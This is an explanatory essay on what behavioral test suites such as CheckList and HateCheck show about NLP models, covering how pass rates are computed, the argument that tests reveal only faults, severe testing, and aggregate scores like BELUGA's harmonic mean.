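# What Behavioral Test Pass Rates Show: Coverage, Aggregate Scores and Their Limits

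## What a behavioral test suite is and how a pass rate is computed

A behavioral test suite is a collection of targeted inputs, each with an expected behavior, that a developer or researcher runs on an AI system to find out what it does well and badly. The tester treats the system as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs. Suites group their inputs by capability, a broad skill such as handling negation or coping with typing errors. Testers usually summarize a run with the pass rate, the share of test cases in which the system behaved as expected. Many papers instead report the failure rate, which is one minus the pass rate. Researchers developed the method around 2020 on language classifiers, models that sort text into a few categories, and have since applied it to large language models, which write free text.

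The standard measure of a classifier is held-out accuracy. Developers train the model on one part of a dataset and measure the share of the remaining examples it answers correctly. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues argued in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) that the held-out examples come from the same source as the training data and have the same biases. If a model has learned a shortcut, such as treating one particular word as a sign of one particular answer, the shortcut will usually work on the held-out examples too. Luz de Araujo and Roth add in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023) that a large and varied held-out set may measure average performance well and still miss the worst cases. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show developers what to fix.

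Negation is a good illustration. Ribeiro and colleagues took two research models of the time, BERT and RoBERTa, and trained them on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews labeled positive or negative. About 18% of the validation sentences in SST-2 contain a negation, and BERT classified 91.5% of those correctly and RoBERTa 93.9%. But on simple sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of cases. RoBERTa failed only 7.2% of these, but 30.2% when neutral words stood between the negation and the word it negates. The comparison is imperfect because the test sentences are about airlines and the training sentences are about films. Still, "wasn't" has the same meaning in both, so a model that had mastered negation in film reviews should also handle it in sentences about airlines.

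### What came from software testing

Ribeiro and colleagues borrowed two kinds of test from software engineering, where testers had long checked programs one function at a time without reading the code. A unit test checks a small piece of behavior against a known right answer. A metamorphic test checks a relation between several outputs, so it doesn't need a known right answer. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) traces this idea to a 1998 report by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu and gives an example from arithmetic. A number and its negative have the same square, so if a program for computing squares returns different values for the two, the tester knows it has a fault without knowing the correct value.

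The same reasoning works on text. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, gives the pair "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent". A sentiment model should give both sentences the same label. Such tests are easy to produce in large numbers because unlabelled text is plentiful and one relation can be used for any number of test cases. However, a model that wrongly labels both sentences negative still passes.

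### The CheckList matrix

Ribeiro and colleagues developed CheckList, a testing method with accompanying software. It arranges tests in a matrix, with capabilities as rows and types of test as columns. They suggest starting with ten capabilities: vocabulary, taxonomy (synonyms, antonyms and the like), robustness to typos and irrelevant changes, named entities, fairness, order of events, negation, coreference (whom a pronoun refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic. They expect users to add capabilities that matter for their own task.

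There are three columns, and the paper illustrates each on Google's commercial sentiment model as it stood in late 2019.

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple labelled cases that check one behavior, like a unit test in software. "Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList" tests negation with sentences such as "I didn't love the food", which should be labelled negative. Google's sentiment model failed 76.4% of these cases.

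An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the output, and the model passes if its output stays the same. One such test replaced place names in real tweets to airlines, such as Cuba with Canada. The sentiment of a tweet does not depend on the destination, but the model failed 20.8% of the time.

A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect. It passes if the output moves in the expected direction, or at least does not move in the wrong one. Here the test added a phrase like "You are lame." to the end of a tweet and checked that the predicted sentiment did not become more positive. It failed in 34.6% of cases.

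The corner of the matrix that the paper prints looks like this, with failure rates in the cells:

| Capability | Minimum functionality test | Invariance test | Directional expectation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15.0% | 16.2% | 34.6% |
| Named entities | 0.0% | 20.8% | not applicable |
| Negation | 76.4% | not applicable | not applicable |

The row for named entities shows why the columns are useful, because a tester with only simple labelled cases would have concluded that the model had no difficulty with names. A cell can be empty or, in a full suite, contain several tests.

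### From a template to test cases

Few people have the patience to write hundreds of sentences about disappointing food. CheckList therefore relies on templates, sentences with blanks that the software fills from word lists. The negation test above uses this one:

I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}.

The paper prints the first few entries of each list: "didn't" and "can't say I" for the negation, "love" and "like" for the positive verb, and "food", "flight" and "service" for the thing. The software takes every combination (the Cartesian product of the lists), which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, from "I didn't love the food" to "I can't say I like the service". All twelve have the same label, negative. The actual lists are longer, and the number of cases is the product of their lengths, so the same template with ten entries in each list would yield 1,000 cases.

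Varying the wording helps because a model might handle "didn't" but fail on "can't say I", and a tester who tried only a few sentences could miss the failure. To lengthen the word lists, a user can mask a word, as in "I really {mask} the flight", and have RoBERTa suggest replacements. The user then sorts the suggestions, which include "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", into positive, negative and neutral. But a thousand sentences from one template still share the same grammatical structure.

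Invariance and directional tests more often start from existing text, which a small program then alters. The documentation for the *CheckList* software (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) includes a program that replaces "John" with "Luke" and with "Mark". It produces two variants of "John is a man", which form one test case together with the original. A sentence without "John", such as "Mary is a woman", produces no variants and is left out of the test.

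Later suites adopted the template method. *HATECHECK* (2020), by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, tests models that detect hate speech. The team generated 3,495 cases from 460 templates and wrote another 406 individually. Five annotators checked every case. On 22 cases, fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label. The team removed these and every other case from the same templates, 173 in all, leaving 3,728. Removing all the cases from a template matters because an error in its label affects every sentence it generates.

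### Capabilities, functionalities and test cases

Between the broad capability and the single sentence there is a middle level, for which Röttger and colleagues supplied the name. In a software standard they cite, a program has a certain functionality if it meets a specified input/output behavior. A functionality of a language model is, likewise, one specific behavior within a capability. In sentiment analysis, negation is a capability. "A negated positive statement is negative" is a functionality within it, and "The movie was not good", with the expected answer "negative", is a test case for that functionality. (Some papers, HateCheck among them, call the top level a functionality class.)

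Test designers must judge how finely to divide a capability. HateCheck has 29 functionalities in 11 classes. It separates hateful from harmless profanity because a model may get one right and the other wrong. For example, a filter that flags every swear word will catch hateful profanity but also flag harmless swearing. The functionalities range in size from 30 to 189 test cases.

### Pass rules and the pass rate

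Luz de Araujo and Roth describe a test case as a pair (X, b). X is the list of inputs in the case, and b is a rule that returns 1 if the model's outputs for the whole list are as expected and 0 if they are not. The pass rate of a functionality F is the average of these ones and zeros:

pass rate of F = (1 / |F|) × Σ b

where |F| is the number of test cases in F and the sum runs over all of them. A sample printout in the CheckList documentation lists 400 cases and 200 fails, hence a rate of 50.0% either way. Even the denominator involves a decision, though. The software lets a tester mark a case as one to which the test does not apply, and then leaves it out of the count.

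A minimum functionality test case passes if the predicted label matches the expected label. Some cases accept more than one label. "The food is not poor" can be labeled positive or neutral, since people use it both ways. The model and the suite may also have different labels. BERT and RoBERTa had learned only "positive" and "negative" from SST-2, so Ribeiro and colleagues counted a prediction as neutral when the probability of positive sentiment was between one third and two thirds. By this rule, BERT failed 94.6% of short neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian". This probably reflects the labels it was trained on more than its ability to interpret the words.

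In CheckList, an invariance test case fails only if the prediction changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1. Suppose a model labels a tweet positive when the probability of positive sentiment is above 0.5. If changing a place name lowers that probability from 0.52 to 0.47, the label flips, but the case passes because the probability moved by only 0.05. A drop from 0.95 to 0.70 also passes, because the label is still positive. A drop from 0.60 to 0.40 fails because it meets both conditions. The tolerance keeps small changes near the boundary from counting as failures.

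Luz de Araujo and Roth allow no such tolerance. They count any change of label as a failure, and if a case has several altered versions, the labels for all of them must match the original's. The number of versions therefore affects the result. If each altered version had an independent 2% chance of flipping the label, the same model would fail a case with one version 2% of the time and a case with ten versions about 18% of the time.

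Directional tests in CheckList also have a tolerance of 0.1. After the tester adds a negative phrase, the case fails if the score for positive sentiment rises by more than 0.1. This rule is lenient because a model passes even if the added phrase has no effect on its score. A model also passes if its score was already very high, since a score of 0.95 can rise by at most 0.05. Very confident predictions are common. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that a BERT model with ordinary training had an average confidence of 0.97 on the sentiment suite.

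Testers of large language models often have only the output text, without probabilities. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests of 36 metamorphic relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, models from 2023 and 2024. The failure rate, computed as above by dividing violations by test groups, averaged 18% and ranged from 0% to 80% across individual relations. Because two free-text answers can differ in wording but agree in meaning, the pass rule had to include a second model that scores their similarity. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni read 937 of the violations and judged only about 60% to be real faults. Some of the rest came from alterations that had changed the meaning of the input, so a failure rate of this kind partly reflects errors in the testing method.

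If a developer reports "92% passed" for a sentiment model, someone who has only that figure can't tell what was in the suite, how the cases were worded or how they were weighted. CheckList's released sentiment suite contains about 68,000 minimum functionality cases, 9,000 directional cases and 8,000 invariance cases, and another suite might leave out negation entirely. The rate might also have been different if a template had been worded as "The {THING} was nothing I could {POS_VERB}". Someone also chose the weights, perhaps unknowingly, by deciding how to average the results. Pooling all the cases gives a case average, in which a functionality with 189 cases counts more than six times as much as one with 30. Taking the plain mean of the functionalities' pass rates gives a functionality average, in which the two count the same.

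## The view that passing tests shows only the absence of particular faults

Several researchers who built early test suites thought that a figure like "92% passed" should count for little in a model's favor. They saw a suite as a tool for finding faults. A model that fails a well-made test case has a fault, because it gets that input wrong. If it passes, the tester knows only that this input did not reveal a fault, and nearly all possible inputs remain untried. A developer who accepts this view will work on fixing the failures but will not treat the pass rate as a grade.

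### Dijkstra's argument about testing

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made this argument about hardware in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970). His university had a machine with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers, and he asked how anyone could know that the circuit was correct. Testing all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. A tester who treats the circuit as a black box can therefore try only a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical multiplications. Dijkstra concluded that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence!"

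Taken literally, this view is too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a tester can try every input of a function that has only a few, and that a test does show the absence of bugs for the inputs it includes. Neither exception helps much with language, because a vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10^30 ten-word strings (though most are nonsense), compared with about 2 × 10^16 multiplications.

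Dijkstra's own remedy was to stop treating the program as a black box. His working paper *Structured programming*, from August 1969, uses the same sentence about bugs and then argues that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program text. Behavioral testing excludes this remedy by definition. The remedy would also be hard to apply to a neural network, which has no program text in which someone could look up the rule for negation.

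### Negative predictive power

Röttger and colleagues brought the argument into behavioral testing with HateCheck. They write that good performance on one of its tests "only reveals the absence of a particular weakness" and need not reflect a strength that generalizes. They call this negative predictive power. They intend the suite for diagnosis, as a complement to held-out sets of real hate speech, and they consider it a misuse of the suite to claim too much from test performance. Later researchers have still used HateCheck as a benchmark.

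They also list what the suite leaves out. They began with 59 candidate functionalities and kept 29. They dropped humor, for instance, because people disagree about which jokes are hateful, along with everything that depends on images, other languages or the surrounding conversation. The suite covers seven protected groups, has no cases that combine slurs with profanity, and does not change as slang changes. A model could pass every case and still miss a hateful joke, or a reply that is hateful only because of the message before it.

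HateCheck's results suggest that a high pass rate may not show even "the absence of a particular weakness". The team tested two commercial filters, Google Jigsaw's Perspective in December 2020 and Two Hat's SiftNinja in January 2021. One functionality tests harmless sentences that negate a hateful one, such as "No Muslim deserves to die". SiftNinja got 96.2% of these right and Perspective 3.8%. Another tests hateful sentences that negate a positive one, such as the statement that some group's lives do not matter. Perspective got 96.4% of these right and SiftNinja 2.9%. A suite with only one of these functionalities would have made one of the filters look almost perfect at negation. SiftNinja's 96.2% does not show that it had no trouble with negation, because it labeled nearly everything harmless and recognized just 9.0% of all the hateful cases in the suite.

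A weakness can also be narrower than the functionality meant to capture it. One of the BERT models in the study scored 39.5% on harmless uses of slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed. It correctly classified all 15 cases with one slur and misclassified all 47 cases with three others.

Röttger and colleagues took the term from Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. To make a contrast set, an expert slightly edits an example from an existing test set, usually so that the right answer changes. For example, a film review that calls the premise "promising" but says the film "fails miserably" becomes one in which the premise is "perfect" and the film creates a deep connection with its audience. A model is consistent on the example if it gets every version right. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets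 and found that models performed up to 25% worse on them than on the original test sets.

But consistency on a contrast set can't confirm that the model gets the whole neighborhood of an example right, because nobody can write out and label all the nearby inputs. A model can get the chosen versions right and still fail on others. The share of examples on which it is consistent is therefore an upper bound on the share whose whole neighborhood it gets right. A plain pass rate isn't an upper bound on accuracy across nearby inputs, because the experts may have chosen unusually hard cases and the model may do better on the rest. Gardner and colleagues add that similar problems affect ordinary held-out test sets.

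They cite Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), whose *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* makes the point about datasets. In the dataset SNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers had been checking such datasets by training a model on the second sentence alone. If it did badly, they took this as a sign that the dataset was hard to cheat on. Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI in which the first sentence was the right answer, such as "Entailment", and each second sentence in the dataset appeared three times, once with each answer. A model that reads only the second sentence can do no better than chance, so the dataset passes the check, but a model that reads both sentences can copy the answer from the first.

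The real SNLI had a milder fault of this sort. A BERT classifier that saw only the second sentence reached 70.1% accuracy. When it also saw the last noun of the first sentence, which seems useless to a human reader, it reached 74.6% and solved 15% of the examples that the usual check had marked as hard. Feng and colleagues doubt that adding more checks would be enough, because if we could write down every test a model needs to pass, we would already have a set of rules that solves the task and wouldn't need the model.

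Negative predictive power has a different meaning in clinical work such as *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment*, where it is the probability that a person does not have a disorder, given a negative test. A high value is therefore reassuring. *Screening for Alcohol Problems* gives an example from a drinking questionnaire. If 10% of a population are at-risk drinkers, 2% of those who screen negative are too, so the predictive value is 98%. If 20% of the population are at-risk drinkers, it falls to 96%. Gardner and colleagues instead use the term to mean that a test result can count against a model but not in its favor. The medical measure could be applied to a test suite, as the share of passing models that are free of the fault, but calculating it would require knowing how common the fault is among models and how often the suite misses it.

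### Why the GLUE team ruled out comparing categories

Two years before CheckList, *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) placed a similar restriction on how a dataset should be used. GLUE is a benchmark of nine language tasks with a public leaderboard. The team added a separate diagnostic set of 1,100 labeled examples, in which a model again decides whether one sentence follows from another. They offered the set for error analysis and qualitative comparison of models, "not as a benchmark", and told users to compare performance between models but not between categories.

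This is because they started from a list of phenomena, such as double negation, and for each one looked for a sentence in news, Reddit posts, Wikipedia or academic papers that they could easily edit into a pair illustrating it. They also note that the task has no natural input distribution. A tester can draw a fair sample of film reviews, which exist whether or not anyone is testing a model, but there is no comparable population of sentence pairs for judging whether one sentence follows from the other.

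If a model gets 80% on active and passive sentences and 60% on double negation, it may be worse at double negation, or the team may have written harder sentences for that test. When two models get 60% and 75% on the same double-negation sentences, a difference in sentence difficulty can't explain the gap.

The GLUE rule applies naturally to the CheckList matrix. Google's sentiment model failed the negation test about five times as often as the vocabulary test, but under the rule we can't conclude that it was five times worse at negation. We can compare different models on the same test. On sentences like "The food is not poor", Google's model failed 54.2% of cases and Amazon's failed 29.4%. The rule also makes it hard to say what an average over categories would measure, which is a problem for scores such as Luz de Araujo and Roth's BELUGA. Even the comparison between models is limited to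 the sentences in the set, since other double negations might reverse the ranking.

### What the fairness and negation tests measured

Ribeiro and colleagues applied the same caution to their own results on fairness. They gave the commercial sentiment models sentences like "I am a black woman", which express no sentiment, and the models always labeled them neutral. The team concluded only that the models were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests", not that they were fair. BERT failed the tests, always predicting negative sentiment when the sentence used "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and positive sentiment for "Asian" and "straight". The same template therefore gave strong evidence of bias in BERT but only weak evidence that the commercial models were fair.

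Another of their tests revealed a failure that a template of simple "I am a ..." sentences would have missed. They gave a BERT model trained for reading comprehension a text saying that one person was not a doctor and another was, and asked who the doctor was. When the doctor was a woman and the other person a man, the model picked the man 89.1% of the time. With the sexes reversed, it picked the woman 3.2% of the time.

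Negation is the best example that defenders of this view have against held-out accuracy. As described above, BERT and RoBERTa were 91.5% and 93.9% accurate on SST-2 sentences containing a negation, but failed simple negation tests.

Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, examined by hand the negations in the validation set of SST-2, which consists of sentences from film reviews. They called a negation important if removing it would change the right answer. The "not" in "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" is important. The "un-" in a sentence about "sheer, unrelenting wretchedness" is unimportant, because the sentence is negative either way. They found that 63% of the negations were unimportant. They then trained RoBERTa on SST-2. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1,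 was 0.95 where the negation was unimportant and 0.86 where it was important.

The 91.5% is therefore largely a measure of how well BERT classifies film reviews that happen to contain a negation. It isn't worthless as evidence about negation, though. A model that ignored negations completely and was otherwise perfect would get about 63% of these sentences right, and BERT did much better. (The comparison is rough, because the two teams did not count negations in the same way.)

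In the tests, BERT failed only 13.2% of cases like "The food is not poor", where the negation comes just before the sentiment word. It failed most cases with the negation at the end of the sentence, and 74.0% of those in which a neutral phrase separated the negation from a positive word. BERT plausibly handled negation close to the sentiment word but not elsewhere. Neither the held-out figure nor an overall pass rate would have provided this useful diagnosis.

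Still, a failure does not always prove a fault in the model, because the form of the question can cause it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses the finding that language models appear less competent when researchers ask them whether a sentence is grammatical than when researchers examine the probabilities the models assign. Similarly, the BERT model discussed earlier "failed" on neutral sentences when it had never learned a neutral label. Dijkstra's multiplication circuit did not have this problem because the correct answer to a multiplication is not in dispute.

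*Line Goes Up?* (2025) defends this view, arguing that high benchmark scores are a very poor guide to general competence, while failures on deliberately altered inputs are strong evidence that competence is missing. Its verdict on the models of early 2025 may not hold for later ones. Separately, giving failures so much more weight than passes seems to me too lopsided as a general rule, because a badly designed test can produce a failure just as a shallow trick can produce a pass, and the tester has to rule out both.

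### How a team could ever decide to release a model

If passing never counts as positive evidence, a team whose model has passed all of the roughly 85,000 cases in CheckList's sentiment suite has no better grounds for releasing it than a team that has run no tests, which is hard to accept. A lecturer at the University of Washington called Dijkstra's remark accurate but "largely immaterial", since the purpose of testing is to build confidence. Röttger and colleagues recommend using held-out data, but Gardner and colleagues extend the argument to held-out test sets, so the team cannot rely on those either. Taken strictly, the view implies that no finite set of examples can show anything good about a model.

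People who hold this view do not always apply it strictly. Röttger and colleagues write that negative predictive power is common "to some extent" to all finite test sets. They also draw a positive conclusion from good results, inferring that Perspective and the two BERT models can distinguish between different uses of certain swear words because these models did well on both hateful and harmless profanity.

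A theory of when such an inference is sound comes from the philosophy of statistics. Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, hold that a claim passes a severe test if two conditions are met:

- the data agree with the claim;
- if the claim were false, the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed with it less well.

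One informal example is a student who gets a very high score on a challenging exam. The score is good evidence that she has mastered the material if a student who had not mastered it would hardly ever score so high. The same score on an easy exam would be poor evidence. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) states the negative half of the principle, that passing a test does not warrant a claim if the claim would probably have passed even if it were false.

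Severity depends on the claim, the test and the result, so one result can support a modest claim well and an ambitious claim badly. Mayo and Spanos illustrate this with a fictional Ms Rosy, who uses 100 measurements to test whether a quantity's mean is at most 12. The sample mean has a standard error of 0.2, and the test rejects the hypothesis only if the sample mean exceeds 12.4. She observes 12.3, so the test does not reject it, and she concludes that the true mean is at most 12.1. But if the true mean were 12.1, a sample mean of 12.3 or lower would occur 84% of the time, so her claim has a severity of only 0.16. On the same data, the claim that the mean is at most 13 has a severity above 0.999.

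Suppose a model passes 100 test cases out of 100. If it failed on 5% of such inputs, it would pass all 100 with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the result is strong evidence that the failure rate is below 5%. If it failed on 1% of them, it would pass all 100 about 37% of the time, so the evidence for a rate below 1% is weak. These calculations assume that the cases are drawn independently from the inputs the claim is about, so they don't apply to a hundred sentences from one template.

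Passing both profanity tests rules out a filter that flags every swear word, which would fail the harmless cases, and one that flags nothing, which would fail the hateful cases. It does not rule out a filter that flags any mention of a protected group, because the hateful cases name a group and the harmless examples that the team prints do not. One of the BERT models may have been doing roughly this. It got 82.9% of the hateful and 99.0% of the harmless profanity right, but only 20.6% of neutral sentences that name a group. Perspective got 84.1% of those neutral sentences right, so its success with profanity is better evidence that it was responding to how people used the swear words.

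The severe-testing reply accepts Dijkstra's point that no suite can show that a model has no faults. A suite can still support the claim that a model lacks a specified fault, provided that models with the fault would probably have failed. Testers can partly check this condition by running the suite on models known to have the fault. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies this principle in a test designed so that a predictive algorithm with the flaw in question would very probably fail.

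Someone has to think of a fault before they can test for it. Microsoft's sentiment model had gone through public benchmarks, in-house benchmarks that included negation, and many rounds of customer complaints and fixes. Ribeiro and colleagues then spent about five hours with the team responsible for it, and together they implemented about 20 new tests and found many bugs the team had not known about. In a separate study, 18 participants each had two hours to test a single BERT model. Those without CheckList found an average of 2.2 bugs that they rated worth fixing, while those with its list of capabilities and its templates found 6.2, so a clean result from the first group would have been weaker evidence that the model had no serious faults.

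Confidence in each of several narrow claims also does not justify the same confidence in all of them together. *Notes on Structured Programming* points out that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of about p^N. A team that was 99% sure of each of HateCheck's 29 functionalities, and treated them as independent, could be only about 75% sure of all of them together. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) reports a similar objection to Mayo's account, that the chance of getting every supporting result shrinks as the number of local claims grows. Mayo answers that piecemeal results can eventually teach researchers enough to test the broader theory severely. For a hate speech filter, that might mean using the functional test results to design a demanding trial on real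 posts.

A release decision usually depends on a narrower claim than that a model has no faults, such as "this filter seldom removes posts that quote hate speech in order to condemn it". A team can then ask whether a filter that often removed such posts would still have passed the tests. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) recommends stating the claim before choosing or judging the evidence. Many benchmarks make this difficult. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found that definitions of what was being measured were often missing or contested, and that only about half of the articles discussed whether their benchmark was valid.

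## The view that pass rates should be combined into a score

A company that needs a hate speech filter has to choose one, whatever the pass rates are. HateCheck tests 29 functionalities, two of which involve negation. Perspective and SiftNinja each got about 96% on one of the negation tests and less than 4% on the other. Neither filter is better on all 29 functionalities, so the pass rates alone do not rank them. The company has to decide how much a percentage point on one functionality is worth compared with a point on another.

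People who favor an aggregate score reply that the buyer makes this decision anyway. If she reads 29 numbers and picks a filter, she has weighted them in her head, where nobody else can check or dispute the weights. A formula also has weights, but anyone can read them. Luz de Araujo and Roth defend their own score partly for this reason, writing that it "makes implicit importance assignments explicit". They also needed a score to compare 25 ways of training a model on three tasks. Contest organizers have the same need, and EvalRS, a competition for recommender systems, included behavioral tests in the score it used to rank entrants.

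### How BELUGA computes its score

BELUGA is a method for finding out what a model learns when developers train it on cases from a behavioral test suite. It starts with the pass rate of each functionality and takes their plain mean, the functionality average, written s_T. It then takes the model's score on ordinary held-out data, written s_iid. For sentiment analysis this is accuracy on the film reviews of SST-2. For paraphrase identification it is accuracy at judging whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same. For reading comprehension it is exact match on the dataset SQuAD, the share of questions for which the model extracts exactly the right words from a passage. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two:

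G = 2 · s_T · s_iid / (s_T + s_iid)

The harmonic mean of two equal numbers is that number. When they differ, it is lower than the ordinary average and closer to the smaller one. For example, 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 50 but a harmonic mean of 18, so a very high result on one half of the score can't make up for a very low result on the other.

A BERT model with ordinary training had an accuracy of 91.74% on SST-2 and a G of 72.94. Solving the formula for the pass rate gives

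s_T = G · s_iid / (2 · s_iid − G) = 72.94 × 91.74 / (183.48 − 72.94) ≈ 60.5

so the model passed about 60.5% of cases in the average functionality. (This figure is derived from the published ones, as are the other pass rates given for BELUGA below.) From there, one more point of pass rate would add about 0.73 to G, and one more point of accuracy about 0.32. The weaker half always counts for more, so the weights differ from one model to the next. That is awkward for a formula that is supposed to make weights visible, although it does direct developers to the half that needs work.

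Within the suite, every functionality has the same small, fixed weight. If Perspective had matched SiftNinja on harmless sentences that negate a hateful one, its average over HateCheck's 29 functionalities would have risen by only 3.2 points. The harmonic mean sharply lowers the score of a model that fails one half of the measure, but a model can still score well while failing one functionality completely. Luz de Araujo and Roth also report the individual pass rates, which a buyer who cares about negated hate would have to check.

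The case for the harmonic mean is clearest in reading comprehension. Luz de Araujo and Roth took a BERT model that already did well on SQuAD and trained it further on cases from the reading suite alone. Its exact match on SQuAD fell from 84.58% to 3.82%, while its pass rate on the functionalities it had trained on rose from about 56% to about 90%. The 90% is inferred from the model's published G, the harmonic mean of the two scores, which was 7.33; rounding in the published figures allows anything from about 86% to 95%. Judging by pass rates alone, a reader would think the model had improved greatly, when it could answer almost no SQuAD questions correctly. An arithmetic mean would have been about 47, which is what a mediocre model might score.

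But G barely responds to the pass rate when exact match is very low. With an exact match of 3.82%, even a perfect pass rate would have given a G of only 7.36. For capabilities left out of the extra training, the same procedure had a G of 6.86, which is close to 7.33 but implies a pass rate of about 34% instead of 90%.

### Testing on functionalities left out of training

A suite tests only some of the behaviors that matter. CheckList's sentiment suite, for example, tests whether changing a person's name alters the prediction, but has no such test for the names of organizations. A model trained on the suite might learn to ignore people's names but not organizations' names. Measuring this directly would require writing the missing tests, so BELUGA holds out parts of the existing suite instead. It trains the model on all functionalities except one, measures the pass rate on the one left out,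 and repeats this for every functionality. The mean of these pass rates then replaces s_T in the formula.

BELUGA does the same with whole capabilities and with the three types of test. A developer therefore gets five G scores: one for a model that has not trained on the suite, one for functionalities the model trained on (always measured on new test cases), and one each for unseen functionalities, unseen capabilities and unseen test types.

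The most reliable training procedure was to train on ordinary data first and then on a mix of ordinary data and test cases. The table gives the average pass rates, in percent, implied by the G scores for the plain version of this procedure.

| Task | No training on tests | Seen functionalities | Unseen functionalities | Unseen capabilities | Unseen test types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 60.5 | 97.2 | 89.3 | 72.0 | 59.5 |
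| Paraphrase identification | 63.2 | 96.8 | 69.6 | 64.7 | 63.8 |
| Reading comprehension | 56.3 | 97.3 | 57.6 | 51.3 | 50.5 |

On all three tasks, the model passed about 97% of cases from functionalities it had trained on. Much of the gain carried over to unseen functionalities in sentiment analysis, but almost none did in reading comprehension, where the model did worse on unseen capabilities than one that had never trained on the tests. A developer could learn very little from the 97% about how the reading comprehension model handles anything the suite's designers left out.

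This result also holds beyond the plain version. Luz de Araujo and Roth combined three ways of mixing the data with eight training techniques, and G was higher for seen functionalities than for any of the unseen groups in all 24 combinations. For sentiment analysis, 20 of the 24 still beat ordinary training significantly on unseen capabilities. Seven did so for paraphrase identification, and none did for reading comprehension.

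A low score for an unseen functionality can be partly a result of how the experiment divides the suite. The paraphrase suite contains pairs that mean the same thing, like "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?", and pairs that don't, like "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?". The templates are nearly identical, so a model trained on only one of these functionalities can learn to give every such pair the same answer and then get the other functionality entirely wrong. If the whole capability is missing from training, the model can't learn this rule and may do better.

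Luz de Araujo and Roth also average the twelve G scores, four for each task, into one number per training procedure. The mixed procedure with stronger dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, scores highest at 79.17. Ordinary training, which uses no test cases, scores 71.74. But on unseen reading capabilities, this mixed procedure has a G of 63.36, lower than the 67.58 for ordinary training. A quarter of the overall average comes from functionalities the models trained on, where the mixed procedure far outscores ordinary training. Someone choosing a reading model for varied use has good reason to ignore the overall ranking.

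### Models that passed by always giving one answer

An invariance test checks only that the answer stays the same, so a model that always gives the same answer passes it. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that a model learned to do nearly this when they trained it further on the invariance and directional tests for sentiment but left out the minimum functionality tests, which have known right answers. It labeled 95.18% of the SST-2 film reviews negative, although only 47.25% were, so its accuracy on those reviews can't have been higher than about 52%. On the minimum functionality tests, it instead labeled only 0.29% of cases negative, when 43.42% were.

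Some of the reading models learned a similar shortcut. On invariance tests, they extracted the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing, and they passed because they did the same after the passage or question changed. They also did this on ordinary SQuAD questions. But they answered the minimum functionality tests almost perfectly because they had trained on cases of that kind. This explains how a model with an exact match of 3.82% could pass about 90% of the suite. Such a model would score well on an average of pass rates alone, but including held-out data in the score exposes the failure.

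A combined score does not expose tests that a model cannot fail. One directional test for sentiment puts "I used to think" in front of a statement and requires that the model not become more confident in its answer. A model that is already as confident as it can be is bound to pass, and the BERT model was usually close to maximum confidence. In a suite of 50 functionalities, five that could not be failed would add ten points to every model's functionality average. Luz de Araujo and Roth also object to directional tests like this one because confidence and strength of feeling differ. A model may be unsure about a sentence because it is ambiguous, not because the sentiment is mild.

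They do not recommend training on behavioral tests with the methods available in 2023. They present G as a way to measure whether later methods do better.

### Putting the rules in the prompt

Large language models allow another approach, in which a developer describes the desired behavior in the prompt without changing the model's parameters. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Functionality learning through specification instructions*, used G to evaluate this approach. They wrote instructions such as "typos in the question are irrelevant to the answer", one for each of the 144 functionalities in four suites. They tested the instructions on seven models, from an 80-million-parameter Flan-T5 to the March 2023 ChatGPT model. To measure performance on an unseen functionality, they removed its instruction from the prompt. For an unseen capability, they removed the instructions for all the functionalities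 in it.

Prompting left a much smaller gap between seen and unseen functionalities than training did. With worked examples in the prompt, ChatGPT's G for sentiment analysis was 89.35 with all the instructions, 87.94 without the relevant one and 90.27 without the relevant group. These small differences may reflect good generalization, or they may mean that the individual instructions had little effect. The model did better still, at 91.32, with worked examples and no instructions. Across all tasks, the instructions raised ChatGPT's average from 59.62 to 60.91 and that of the largest Flan-T5 model from 64.89 to 66.23. They lowered the averages of the three smallest models, and no combination of model and prompt beat its baseline on every task.

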